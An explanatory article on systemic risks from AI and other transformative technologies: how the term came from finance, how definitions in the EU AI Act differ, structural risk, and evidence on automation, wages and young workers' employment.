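# Systemic risks from AI and other transformative technologies: displacement, concentration, coordination failure and tail risk

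## What makes a risk systemic

A transformative technology changes how most of an economy or society works. Steam power and electricity did this, and many researchers and officials expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to do it next. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology policy at the European Commission, called AI "a transformative technology" in August 2026 and warned that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

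The main case below is general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. It has spread quickly and unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, says leading systems have at least 700 million weekly users. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under a tenth.

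With older technologies such as railways, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, much more of the danger comes from how the technology connects people than from any single train, warhead or laboratory. Railways tied distant markets and armies to common timetables. Nuclear weapons made each nuclear government's safety depend on its rivals' decisions. Biotechnology lets people alter organisms that can then spread by themselves.

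A systemic risk is the possibility of harm to a whole economy or society that arises or spreads through the links between its parts. Writers on AI also use the term in narrower, conflicting ways. The conflict is easier to understand by starting with finance, where the term is older.

### The term in finance

Interest in the problem goes back to the bank failures of the 1930s. The term itself entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, according to the history in Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Academic economists picked it up slowly. Gerald Dwyer, writing in the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009), searched the economics database EconLit and found no title containing the phrase before 1994, and that one belonged to a book review. He thought this origin in policy debate explained why people so often used the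 term with no precise meaning in mind. (It is also easy to confuse with "systematic risk", which in the standard theory of asset prices means the risk that comes from movements of the stock market as a whole.)

Dwyer preferred George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott's definition of systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts, with most of the parts moving together. After the 2008 crisis, *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), by staff of the IMF, BIS and FSB, offered a more practical definition. It requires a disruption of financial services that starts from damage to the financial system and could seriously hurt the rest of the economy. A fall in house prices meets this definition if it weakens banks so much that they stop lending, but not if it only makes households poorer.

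A hypothetical example shows how one default can ruin five banks. Each bank has capital of 10, so it becomes insolvent if it loses more than 10. Bank 2 has lent 12 to bank 1, bank 3 has lent 12 to bank 2, and so on up to bank 5. If bank 1 fails and repays nothing, bank 2 loses 12 and fails too. It cannot repay bank 3, which also loses 12, and the failures continue through bank 5.

With loans of 8, the losses from the same default stop at bank 2, which still has capital of 2 after losing 8 and repays bank 3 in full.

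Amini, Cont and Minca (2011), in *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, state the general rule. Bank i fails when

c(i) < Σ (1 − R) × e(i, j)

where c(i) is its capital, e(i, j) is the amount it stands to lose if bank j defaults, R is the fraction of a bad debt that creditors recover, and the sum runs over the banks that have already failed. The example sets R at zero, and a lot depends on that. If creditors recovered a fifth of their money, bank 2 would lose 9.6 instead of 12 and the chain would break at once. Amini and colleagues defend zero as the most realistic assumption for the short term, because claims on a failed bank stay frozen until its liquidation, which can take months. The older Eisenberg–Noe model instead shares out whatever the failed bank still owns. As *Systemic Cascades On Inhomogeneous Random Financial Networks* (2019) explains, that model assumes bankruptcy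 itself costs nothing, which removes one of the ways in which losses grow as they spread.

The example also shows why banks left to themselves tend to build such chains. The managers of bank 1 weigh their own risks and returns and have no reason to count the losses of bank 5, with which they have never dealt. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the IMF, BIS and FSB staff put it at the centre of their definition. To find the institutions whose failure would matter most, the staff proposed looking at size, interconnectedness and whether another institution could take over the same service.

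The chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* distinguishes a "domino" model of financial crises, in which failures spread from one bank to the next, from a "tsunami" model, in which one shock hits every bank at once. The two can combine. If all five banks in the earlier example with loans of 8 lose 3 on bad mortgages, none fails, but each has only 7 of capital left. If bank 1 then defaults, the loss of 8 brings down bank 2, then bank 3, and so on until all five have failed. Without the mortgage losses, only bank 1 would have failed.

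### Two meanings for AI

The term "systemic risk" moved beyond finance before anyone applied it to AI. In 2003 the OECD defined systemic risks as those that affect the critical systems of a society, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes this history and argues that the term's meaning changed. In finance, failures begin and spread inside one system, whereas much of the harm expected from AI comes from how models interact with society, which is far broader and less clearly defined than a financial system.

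Two definitions now matter most, and they pick out different things.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI. They sort all AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic group includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own views and act on them. These risks can materialise even when nothing malfunctions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise emphasises that systemic harm can arise from many AI systems that all work exactly as their designers intended.

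The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk differently. Point 65 in the European Commission's text of *Article 3* limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change this wording.

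The definition has had teeth since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to evaluate models and fine their providers. The Commission, as Help Net Security reported, described the duty on the most advanced models as one of addressing "risks of large-scale harm". Its examples were incidents with nuclear or radioactive material, chemicals or biological agents, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, and damage to fundamental rights. (The EU's Code of Practice for these models has its own list, which belongs with the comparison of classifications further on.)

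The two definitions differ on a case in which one person uses a single very capable model to help make a biological weapon. Under the Act, this is a central example of systemic risk, because it comes from what the most advanced models can do and threatens public health on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use, because the danger requires only one model and one user and depends little on widespread deployment.

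Suppose that thousands of firms replace writers and translators with cheap models that are good but some way behind the best. Bengio and colleagues count this as a systemic risk, and it is the first one they discuss. Under the EU AI Act it probably is not one, because the harm is not specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This case is less clear than the first, however. The Act mentions "society as a whole", and *Recital 110*, a part of the preamble that helps readers interpret the articles, lists effects on economic security among its examples. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) adopts the Act's definition and still counts large disruptions of the labour market as systemic risks. Whether the Act covers this case depends on how strictly one reads "specific".

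Hacker and colleagues see no reason for the Act to treat large-scale manipulation or discrimination as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train it. They object that this threshold could miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure but include a very large one that few people use. The bank example supports their argument, because bank 1 was dangerous due to the loans made to it, and inspecting bank 1 alone would not have revealed how its failure would affect bank 5.

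The Act's computation threshold is a weak account of what makes a risk systemic, but it is a reasonable trigger for scrutiny. A regulator has to decide which companies carry extra duties before harm occurs, and can check how much computation went into a model long before anyone knows where it will be used.

### The structural perspective

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where a person does something harmful with a system, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division directs attention to the last step before the harm and misses what led up to it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the incentives and conditions under which people make decisions, and how those conditions shape the technology in turn.

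Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical case is the outbreak of the First World War. European armies in 1914 planned to mobilise by rail, on timetables that interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this pushed governments towards a general war even though they saw themselves as acting in defence. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as designed. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as evidence for it.

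They make the same kind of argument about AI and nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works when each side knows the other could still strike back after being hit. If AI made submarines and mobile missile launchers much easier to track, a government might doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. In a crisis it would then feel pressure to escalate early, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if the war involved no AI systems.

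The Uber crash shows that influence also runs the other way, from surroundings to technology. In early 2018 one of the company's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

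Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a test from such cases. If the level of risk would stay roughly the same even if one actor behaved better, the cause is structural. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Displacement of workers by AI easily counts as structural under this test, since a firm that declines to automate leaves its competitors free to do so. The Uber crash is harder to classify. A more careful engineer would have faced the same pressures, but a chief executive who had promised the unit another five years might have removed many of them. The result depends on which actor one picks, and the test works best where no single actor has that much influence.

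"Structural" and "systemic" overlap but differ in meaning. In the chain of five banks with loans of 12, if only bank 3 raises its capital to 13, it survives the loss and repays bank 4, which saves the rest of the row. The collapse is systemic, yet one bank can prevent most of it. The Uber crash was structural but not systemic, because market pressure helped to cause it but the harm fell on one victim and did not spread through society. Some critics doubt that "structural risk" is a useful category, but I think we still need to ask whether a particular danger is structural.

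### Large-scale, catastrophic and existential risks

"Large-scale" refers only to the amount of harm. Road accidents kill many people every year, but mostly in separate crashes that do little to cause others, so the total harm is large-scale without being systemic. Hacker and colleagues compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They found four recurring features: large scale, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, harm that may be irreversible, and complex connections that let damage spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

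"Catastrophic" describes severity. A catastrophe causes loss of life or destruction so great that ordinary institutions cannot cope, though writers set different thresholds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed a quarter of humanity would be catastrophic on any definition, but existential only if humanity could never recover.

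A risk can be systemic without being catastrophic or existential, and the reverse is also true. An asteroid could end human life without its harm spreading through any social or economic link, which makes it an existential risk but not a systemic one. The failure of five small banks is systemic for their customers' economy but far from catastrophic. A pandemic can be both systemic and catastrophic. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the example of a highly infectious virus that global travel carries from country to country before a vaccine exists. An event can also be systemic in its reach and still very unlikely.

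Systemic risks also vary in speed. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 documents and concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to build up over time and rarely have a single source. Even a slow process could be existential if it led people to lose control of their future permanently, without any single disaster.

### Four classes of risk

The society-wide risks of AI and similar technologies fall roughly into four classes. Displacement occurs when machines replace people in paid tasks. Concentration occurs when economic or political power gathers in fewer hands. A coordination failure is an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. A tail risk is a small chance of an extreme loss.

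These classes recur across many lists of AI risks. The division is provisional, and later sections test it. One weakness is that it mixes different kinds of things. Displacement and concentration happen to a society, coordination failure often causes other events, and "tail risk" describes how likely and how severe a loss is. One event can therefore belong to several classes. The speeds in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

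| Class | What goes wrong | How fast | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | People lose paid work, or earn less from it, faster than they can find or train for other work | Years to decades; faster in single occupations | Publishers replace most of their translators with AI systems |
| Concentration | A few companies, officials or governments gain power that others can no longer check | Usually years; a seizure of political power could take days | AI favours the largest firms, and two or three of them take over a market |
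| Coordination failure | Each actor takes a risk because it expects its rivals to, and all end up worse off | Pressure builds over months or years; a crisis can break in hours | Armed forces field autonomous weapons they consider unsafe, for fear of falling behind |
| Tail risk | A rare event causes losses far greater than all the ordinary ones | Long periods without harm, then days to months | Someone uses an AI model to help create a pathogen that starts a pandemic |

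## How automation displaces workers

Displacement covers four events that people often treat as one, though each can happen without the next: a machine takes over a task, a worker loses a job, unemployment rises, and wages fall.

Suppose an insurance office employs ten clerks who read claim forms, check them against policies and phone customers. The office then automates one of these tasks by buying software that reads the forms. The clerks can all keep their jobs if they spend the extra time on the phone, or if lower costs let the office win more customers. If the office dismisses two clerks and both find work elsewhere within a month, the office has two fewer jobs but unemployment hardly changes. If neither finds work, unemployment rises, but the eight remaining clerks may still earn what they did before. Pay can also fall without dismissals, for instance if clerks across the industry accept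 less because they know software could replace them.

In the models of full automation discussed below, wages adjust until everyone has work, so all the harm to workers appears as lower pay. Predicting mass unemployment requires an extra argument, such as that people cannot retrain quickly enough.

### Tasks, output and wages

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either people or machines. In this framework, automation affects workers in two opposite ways. When firms move tasks from people to machines, people do a smaller part of production and receive a smaller share of its income, which is called the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more of the work that people still do. This is called the productivity effect.

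Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, at least at first. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) and the demand for labour. They attribute slow employment growth in the three decades before their article to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

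In its simplest form, the result for pay is

wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is 100 and labour's share of output is 80%, so the average wage is 80. Automation then cuts labour's share to 70%. If output per worker rises 10% to 110, the average wage still falls to 77. It returns to 80 only when output per worker reaches 80 / 0.7 = 114.3, a rise of 14.3%. If new tasks bring labour's share back up to 75%, output per worker needs to rise by only 6.7% to restore the original wage.

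The formula is true by definition, because the labour share is total wages divided by total output. It cannot explain why either number changes, and it gives only an average, which can rise while many people's pay falls. It does help show why mediocre machines can be worse for wages than excellent ones. If an hour of a clerk's work costs 20 and the software that replaces it costs 19, the clerk loses the task, just as they would if the software cost 1. But the saving is 1 instead of 19, so there is little extra output to make up for the lost share.

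### Engels' pause

Industrial Britain is the usual example of wages lagging behind output for decades. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, reports that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real (inflation-adjusted) wage grew by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next sixty years the real wage grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half in the mid-19th, then returned to its old level by about 1900.

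Allen explains both phases by the supply of capital. The new technology raised the return on investment from about 10% a year to over 20%, and more of national income went to business owners, who saved and invested part of it. By mid-century the stock of machines and buildings had caught up with what the technology required, and from then on wages rose with output.

Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen sets these aside largely because his model reproduces the two phases without them. That is a weak reason, since a model that included food prices might fit just as well.

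Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes Allen's figures for output per worker and real wages. He calculates that Allen's method should give a 39% rise in output per worker. The 12% rise in real wages is based on an index by Charles Feinstein, whereas Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18%. With these corrections, output per worker still grew more than wages, but by a smaller margin.

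Crafts's larger objection concerns prices. Historians measure living standards by dividing wages by the price of what workers bought, but to measure labour's share they have to divide by the price of everything the country produced, so that wages and output are measured in the same prices. The choice mattered in this period because exports such as cotton cloth were getting much cheaper. Adjusted by the price of national output, wages rose 65% between 1780 and 1850, while output per worker rose 54%. Crafts therefore finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. Profits also took a growing share, mostly at the expense of landowners.

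Allen partly answered this in his original article. He also calculated the share without adjusting for prices, and found that it still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that calculation relies on Deane and Cole's national income figures, and Crafts considers their estimate of productivity growth between 1800 and 1830 much too high.

The wage data are also disputed. Gregory Clark's series shows real wages rising by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and one by Humphries and Weisdorf shows 35%. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf used payments to workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a day labourer worked. If either series is right, there was hardly a pause in wage growth. Allen rejects Clark's figures, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Feinstein's.

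Even using Feinstein's wage estimates, machines may not be the main reason wages grew slowly. Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate that the pre-industrial economy could absorb without wages falling. Crafts estimates that in earlier times such population growth would have cut real wages by about 25%, but they rose by 11.6%.

Both sides have kept their positions. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, again described the average real wage as flat from 1770 to 1840, and the journal version of Crafts's article (2022) repeats that labour's share changed little. I am more convinced that living standards lagged than that machines caused the lag. The episode is also limited as a precedent for AI. Productivity grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770, so the period cannot show what happens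 when machines take over tasks quickly.

### The argument that AI is different

Earlier machines left people with tasks to move to. A steam engine could drive a loom but could not keep accounts or inspect the cloth. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens if this stops being true. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. The argument that it would end the old pattern rests on four premises:

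1. All work consists of small, basic tasks that never change. A new job only combines them in a new way.
2. Machines can do a basic task once they have enough computing power for it, and the limit on what they can do keeps rising.
3. The tasks people can do have some maximum complexity, because a human brain can perform only so much computation.
4. Firms use machines wherever these are cheaper, and society lets them.

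If all four hold, machines will eventually be able to do every basic task. From then on, they can also do any new job as soon as it is invented, so new tasks no longer restore labour's share.

Korinek and Suh assume that new jobs are made up of basic tasks people already do. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before these systems existed. A sceptic could reply that a machine might manage each step and still fail at the whole job. Korinek and Suh rule this out by definition, because they count planning and keeping track of the plan as basic tasks. Whether actual AI systems that manage each step can also do the whole job has to be tested separately.

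"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" also models cases that relax its other premises. In one, the complexity of tasks has no maximum, so some work always remains for people, and wages may rise forever. Another includes "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough such jobs would keep wages growing.

A less obvious result is that wages can fall long before machines can do everything. Take an economy with one worker and K units of capital, in which machines can do a fraction a of all tasks. If a shortage in one task is hard to make up for with more of another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), Korinek and Suh's equations reduce to

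output = 1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = output² × (1 − a)²

The table applies them to K = 4. The numbers are only an illustration.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.20 | 2.56 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Early automation raises the wage substantially, because workers can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Between 50% and 60% of tasks automated, labour's share of output falls by a fifth and output rises by a quarter, so the wage is the same at both points. After that, output grows too slowly to offset the fall in labour's share, and the wage declines. At 80%, an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital, and the wage stays at 1 however much further automation goes.

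More capital can reverse the fall. With 80% of tasks automated and K = 9 instead of 4, the wage is 3.24. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, much like the process Allen saw in 19th-century Britain. But once machines can do every task, the wage drops to 1 however much capital there is.

In their long-run results, with the parameter values they chose, wages keep growing as long as automation removes less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that rate is 9% and collapse when it exceeds 18%.

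Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. If 1% of the remaining unautomated tasks are automated each year, output and wages both grow at around 2%, as they have in rich countries over the past century. If full automation arrives after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. If it arrives after five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, rapid automation lowers wages early on, but some difficult tasks take much longer to automate, and wages start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has built up.

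The dates, which are not forecasts, use periods of five and 20 years from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. The economy's growth rate of 18% a year after full automation follows from the chosen parameters. The order of events is more informative than these figures, particularly that wages collapse while some work still needs people.

Resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh's slow scenario includes a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

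### Comparative advantage and its limit

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do is David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which implies that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because its time and resources are limited. Computing power is limited too. A chip being used to draft a contract cannot also be used to design a drug, so it may make sense to leave some work to people even if AI could do it better.

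*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) accepts this and works out what people would earn. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. Suppose an AI system needs one unit of computing power to replace an hour of contract drafting and ten to replace an hour of home care, and that each unit could produce goods worth $2 elsewhere. Someone who can do both jobs should choose home care, where an hour of work saves $20 worth of computing. But no employer will pay more than $20 an hour, because the machine would then be cheaper. If a better algorithm can do the same care with four units, the maximum wage falls to $8.

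People therefore keep work and a positive wage, but the ceiling on that wage does not rise as the economy grows. Labour's share of income tends towards zero because computing power keeps expanding while the human contribution does not. Most income goes to the owners of computing power. A later section discusses the political effects.

Restrepo argues that people could not escape the ceiling by specialising in work the economy cannot do without. He defines "bottleneck" work as work that growth continually requires more of, and his examples include energy production and logistics. If only people did such work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until using computers for it became profitable. The work left entirely to people would be "supplementary", meaning that the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and judicial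 work as possible examples. Wages there would also stay below the cost of automation, since otherwise firms would automate the work.

Labour's share of income may not approach zero for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21, which would match at most 100,000 brains. But the estimate for computers dates from early 2023, and a machine may need far less computation than a brain for the same task. Korinek and Suh note that an arithmetic operation takes a computer one step but probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions.

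Restrepo also proves that, if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy they would gain nothing by this, so they must already earn at least as much as they would there.

This looks hard to reconcile with Korinek and Suh, whose parameters imply that wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level. The results differ because Restrepo's model starts with an economy that has no computing power, while Korinek and Suh's starts with machines already doing about 61% of tasks, which has raised wages well above what people could earn unaided. The table above shows both results, since the wage more than doubles and then falls back to 1, where it began. People today would compare their pay with what they earn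 now, with the help of existing machines, and Restrepo's guarantee doesn't rule out a fall from that level. A zone without AI would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails when such inputs are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

How quickly wages approach the ceiling depends on what limits automation. If the constraint is computing power, firms automate gradually, and workers move to other tasks along the way. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery can eliminate a whole line of work at once. Workers whose skills are still hard to automate may then earn large premiums until their last task is automated and their pay drops abruptly. In Restrepo's model, displaced workers take up their next task immediately. Actual workers would need time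 to search and retrain, so sudden discoveries could also cause unemployment, which the model leaves out.

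## What employment data show about displacement by AI

By late 2026, the US labour market showed its clearest sign of trouble among people looking for a first job, as firms hired fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused, and none of the main studies finds widespread job losses across a whole economy.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

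The most discussed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by "exposure", an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do, and split them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap is the study's headline figure, and it is easy to misread as a 19% fall in employment. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

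Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. If demand for customer service or software had collapsed, firms would probably have cut experienced staff too.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. So the typical person affected failed to get a job rather than losing one. Base pay barely changed, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. So far the adjustment has come through hiring, whereas in the models of full automation it comes through wages.

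Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. These distinguish requests that hand over a task (automation) from requests for help doing it (augmentation). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10% for each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation, and the effect was smaller for older workers. More augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment among people over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI itself affects employment, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in office work would track how people use a chatbot.

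Among firms that ADP observed from 2018 onwards, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9 points. The payroll data cannot show whether this adjustment is right. It is right if the pandemic damaged graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers, but it wrongly removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

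Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position for young workers rose 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, returning exposed jobs to roughly their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, past the point where a simple return to normal should have ended.

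The most serious doubt about the ADP data is whether the company's clients represent the US workforce, since the sample leans towards large firms and occupations exposed to AI. In the government's American Community Survey, the employment gap between the most and least exposed jobs for the youngest workers grew by only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. The comparable figure in the ADP sample is 13.2 points.

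Other government records agree more closely with the payroll data. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used records that link employers to their employees and found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. The main cause was again fewer hires. But these records classify people by industry, so a bank's programmers and its security guards count as equally exposed.

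The timing also casts doubt on AI as an explanation. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but ten months later, in September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to the think tank Employ America. That survey counts firms rather than workers, and some employers may have stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. Even so, so few firms seem unlikely to have caused a large and immediate drop.

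### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that working from home, more than AI, has made firms less willing to hire inexperienced applicants. Training a junior employee takes up a senior colleague's time, which is worthwhile for the firm only if the junior learns quickly and stays. Working from home makes it harder to supervise people and slows their learning. The paper cites research on engineers in which sitting near co-workers increased the feedback people received by 18.3%.

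The jobs most exposed to AI also tend to be the easiest to do from home, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to AI and again by how easily people can do them from home, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A study that measures only one of the two will therefore tend to include the effect of the other in its results.

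Researchers examined 243 million new hires, mostly reconstructed from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When considered separately, an increase of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When both were included in one equation, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimated that by 2025 remote work had shifted about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts from junior to senior, relative to carpenters.

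Lambert and Schindler also ran a test based on whether firms offered remote work in their 2021 and 2022 job advertisements, rather than on exposure scores for remote work. They matched firms whose mix of occupations made them about equally likely to adopt remote work, then compared those that offered it with those that didn't. The firms that offered remote work later hired a smaller share of juniors. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across occupations, though firms that chose remote work may have differed in other ways.

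The Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the share of juniors among new hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But remote work alone doesn't easily explain the timing either. It spread in 2020, and the gap in the ADP data was still widening six years later, so its effect would have had to keep growing.

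Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their payroll data. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced the 18-point difference only to 15 points. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams may be measuring different groups of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people, while Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by the position and the applicant's work history, so a 40-year-old who changes career could count as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study.

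To separate the two causes, researchers need jobs in which only one of them is present.

| | Hard to do from home | Easy to do from home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More exposed to AI | Bank tellers, receptionists, bookkeeping clerks | Software developers, technical writers |
| Less exposed to AI | Electricians, janitors | Family therapists, lawyers, sales managers |

If AI is responsible, hiring of juniors should weaken for tellers as well as software developers, because both jobs are exposed to AI. If remote work is responsible, hiring should weaken for therapists, who can often work from home, but not for tellers, who usually can't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in young people's employment in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home. But few such jobs fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so they had to combine the two most exposed fifths.

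Better data would record when each firm went remote, when it began to use AI, and the ages of the people it hired. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted only one of the two. Even this might not separate the effects, because firms that adopted remote work seem to have been more likely to adopt AI afterwards. Deming suggests this is because remote work broke junior jobs into standard, written tasks, which are easier to automate. If so, part of the effect on hiring comes from remote work and AI together.

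Interest rates are another possible cause, since they began to rise in March 2022. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates barely changes the ADP estimate, but the measure of that response comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

AI probably accounts for some of the decline in hiring of young people, but how much is unclear. Without AI, it is hard to explain why the decline is linked to tasks that people hand over to Claude, or why the gap keeps widening. The 19% figure is a difference between groups of jobs, and treating it as the effect of AI assumes that the groups differ in no other way.

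### Workers who use AI, and recent graduates

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, but researchers can also survey workers to find out who uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked such surveys in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching, and the records ran to December 2024.

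Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes for those that had not. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version of the research found the same for early-career jobs. Yet most employers in the occupations studied had adopted chatbots, and many workers had new tasks, such as generating content and overseeing AI. This looks like the reinstatement of tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, though on too small a scale to have a detectable effect on average pay.

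The Danish result is good evidence against large early effects. It is weaker evidence about later ones, because the records end before much more capable systems arrived. Firms that were growing anyway may also be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide job losses. And if all employers in an occupation become more cautious about hiring, including those that don't use AI, a comparison between users and non-users won't show the change.

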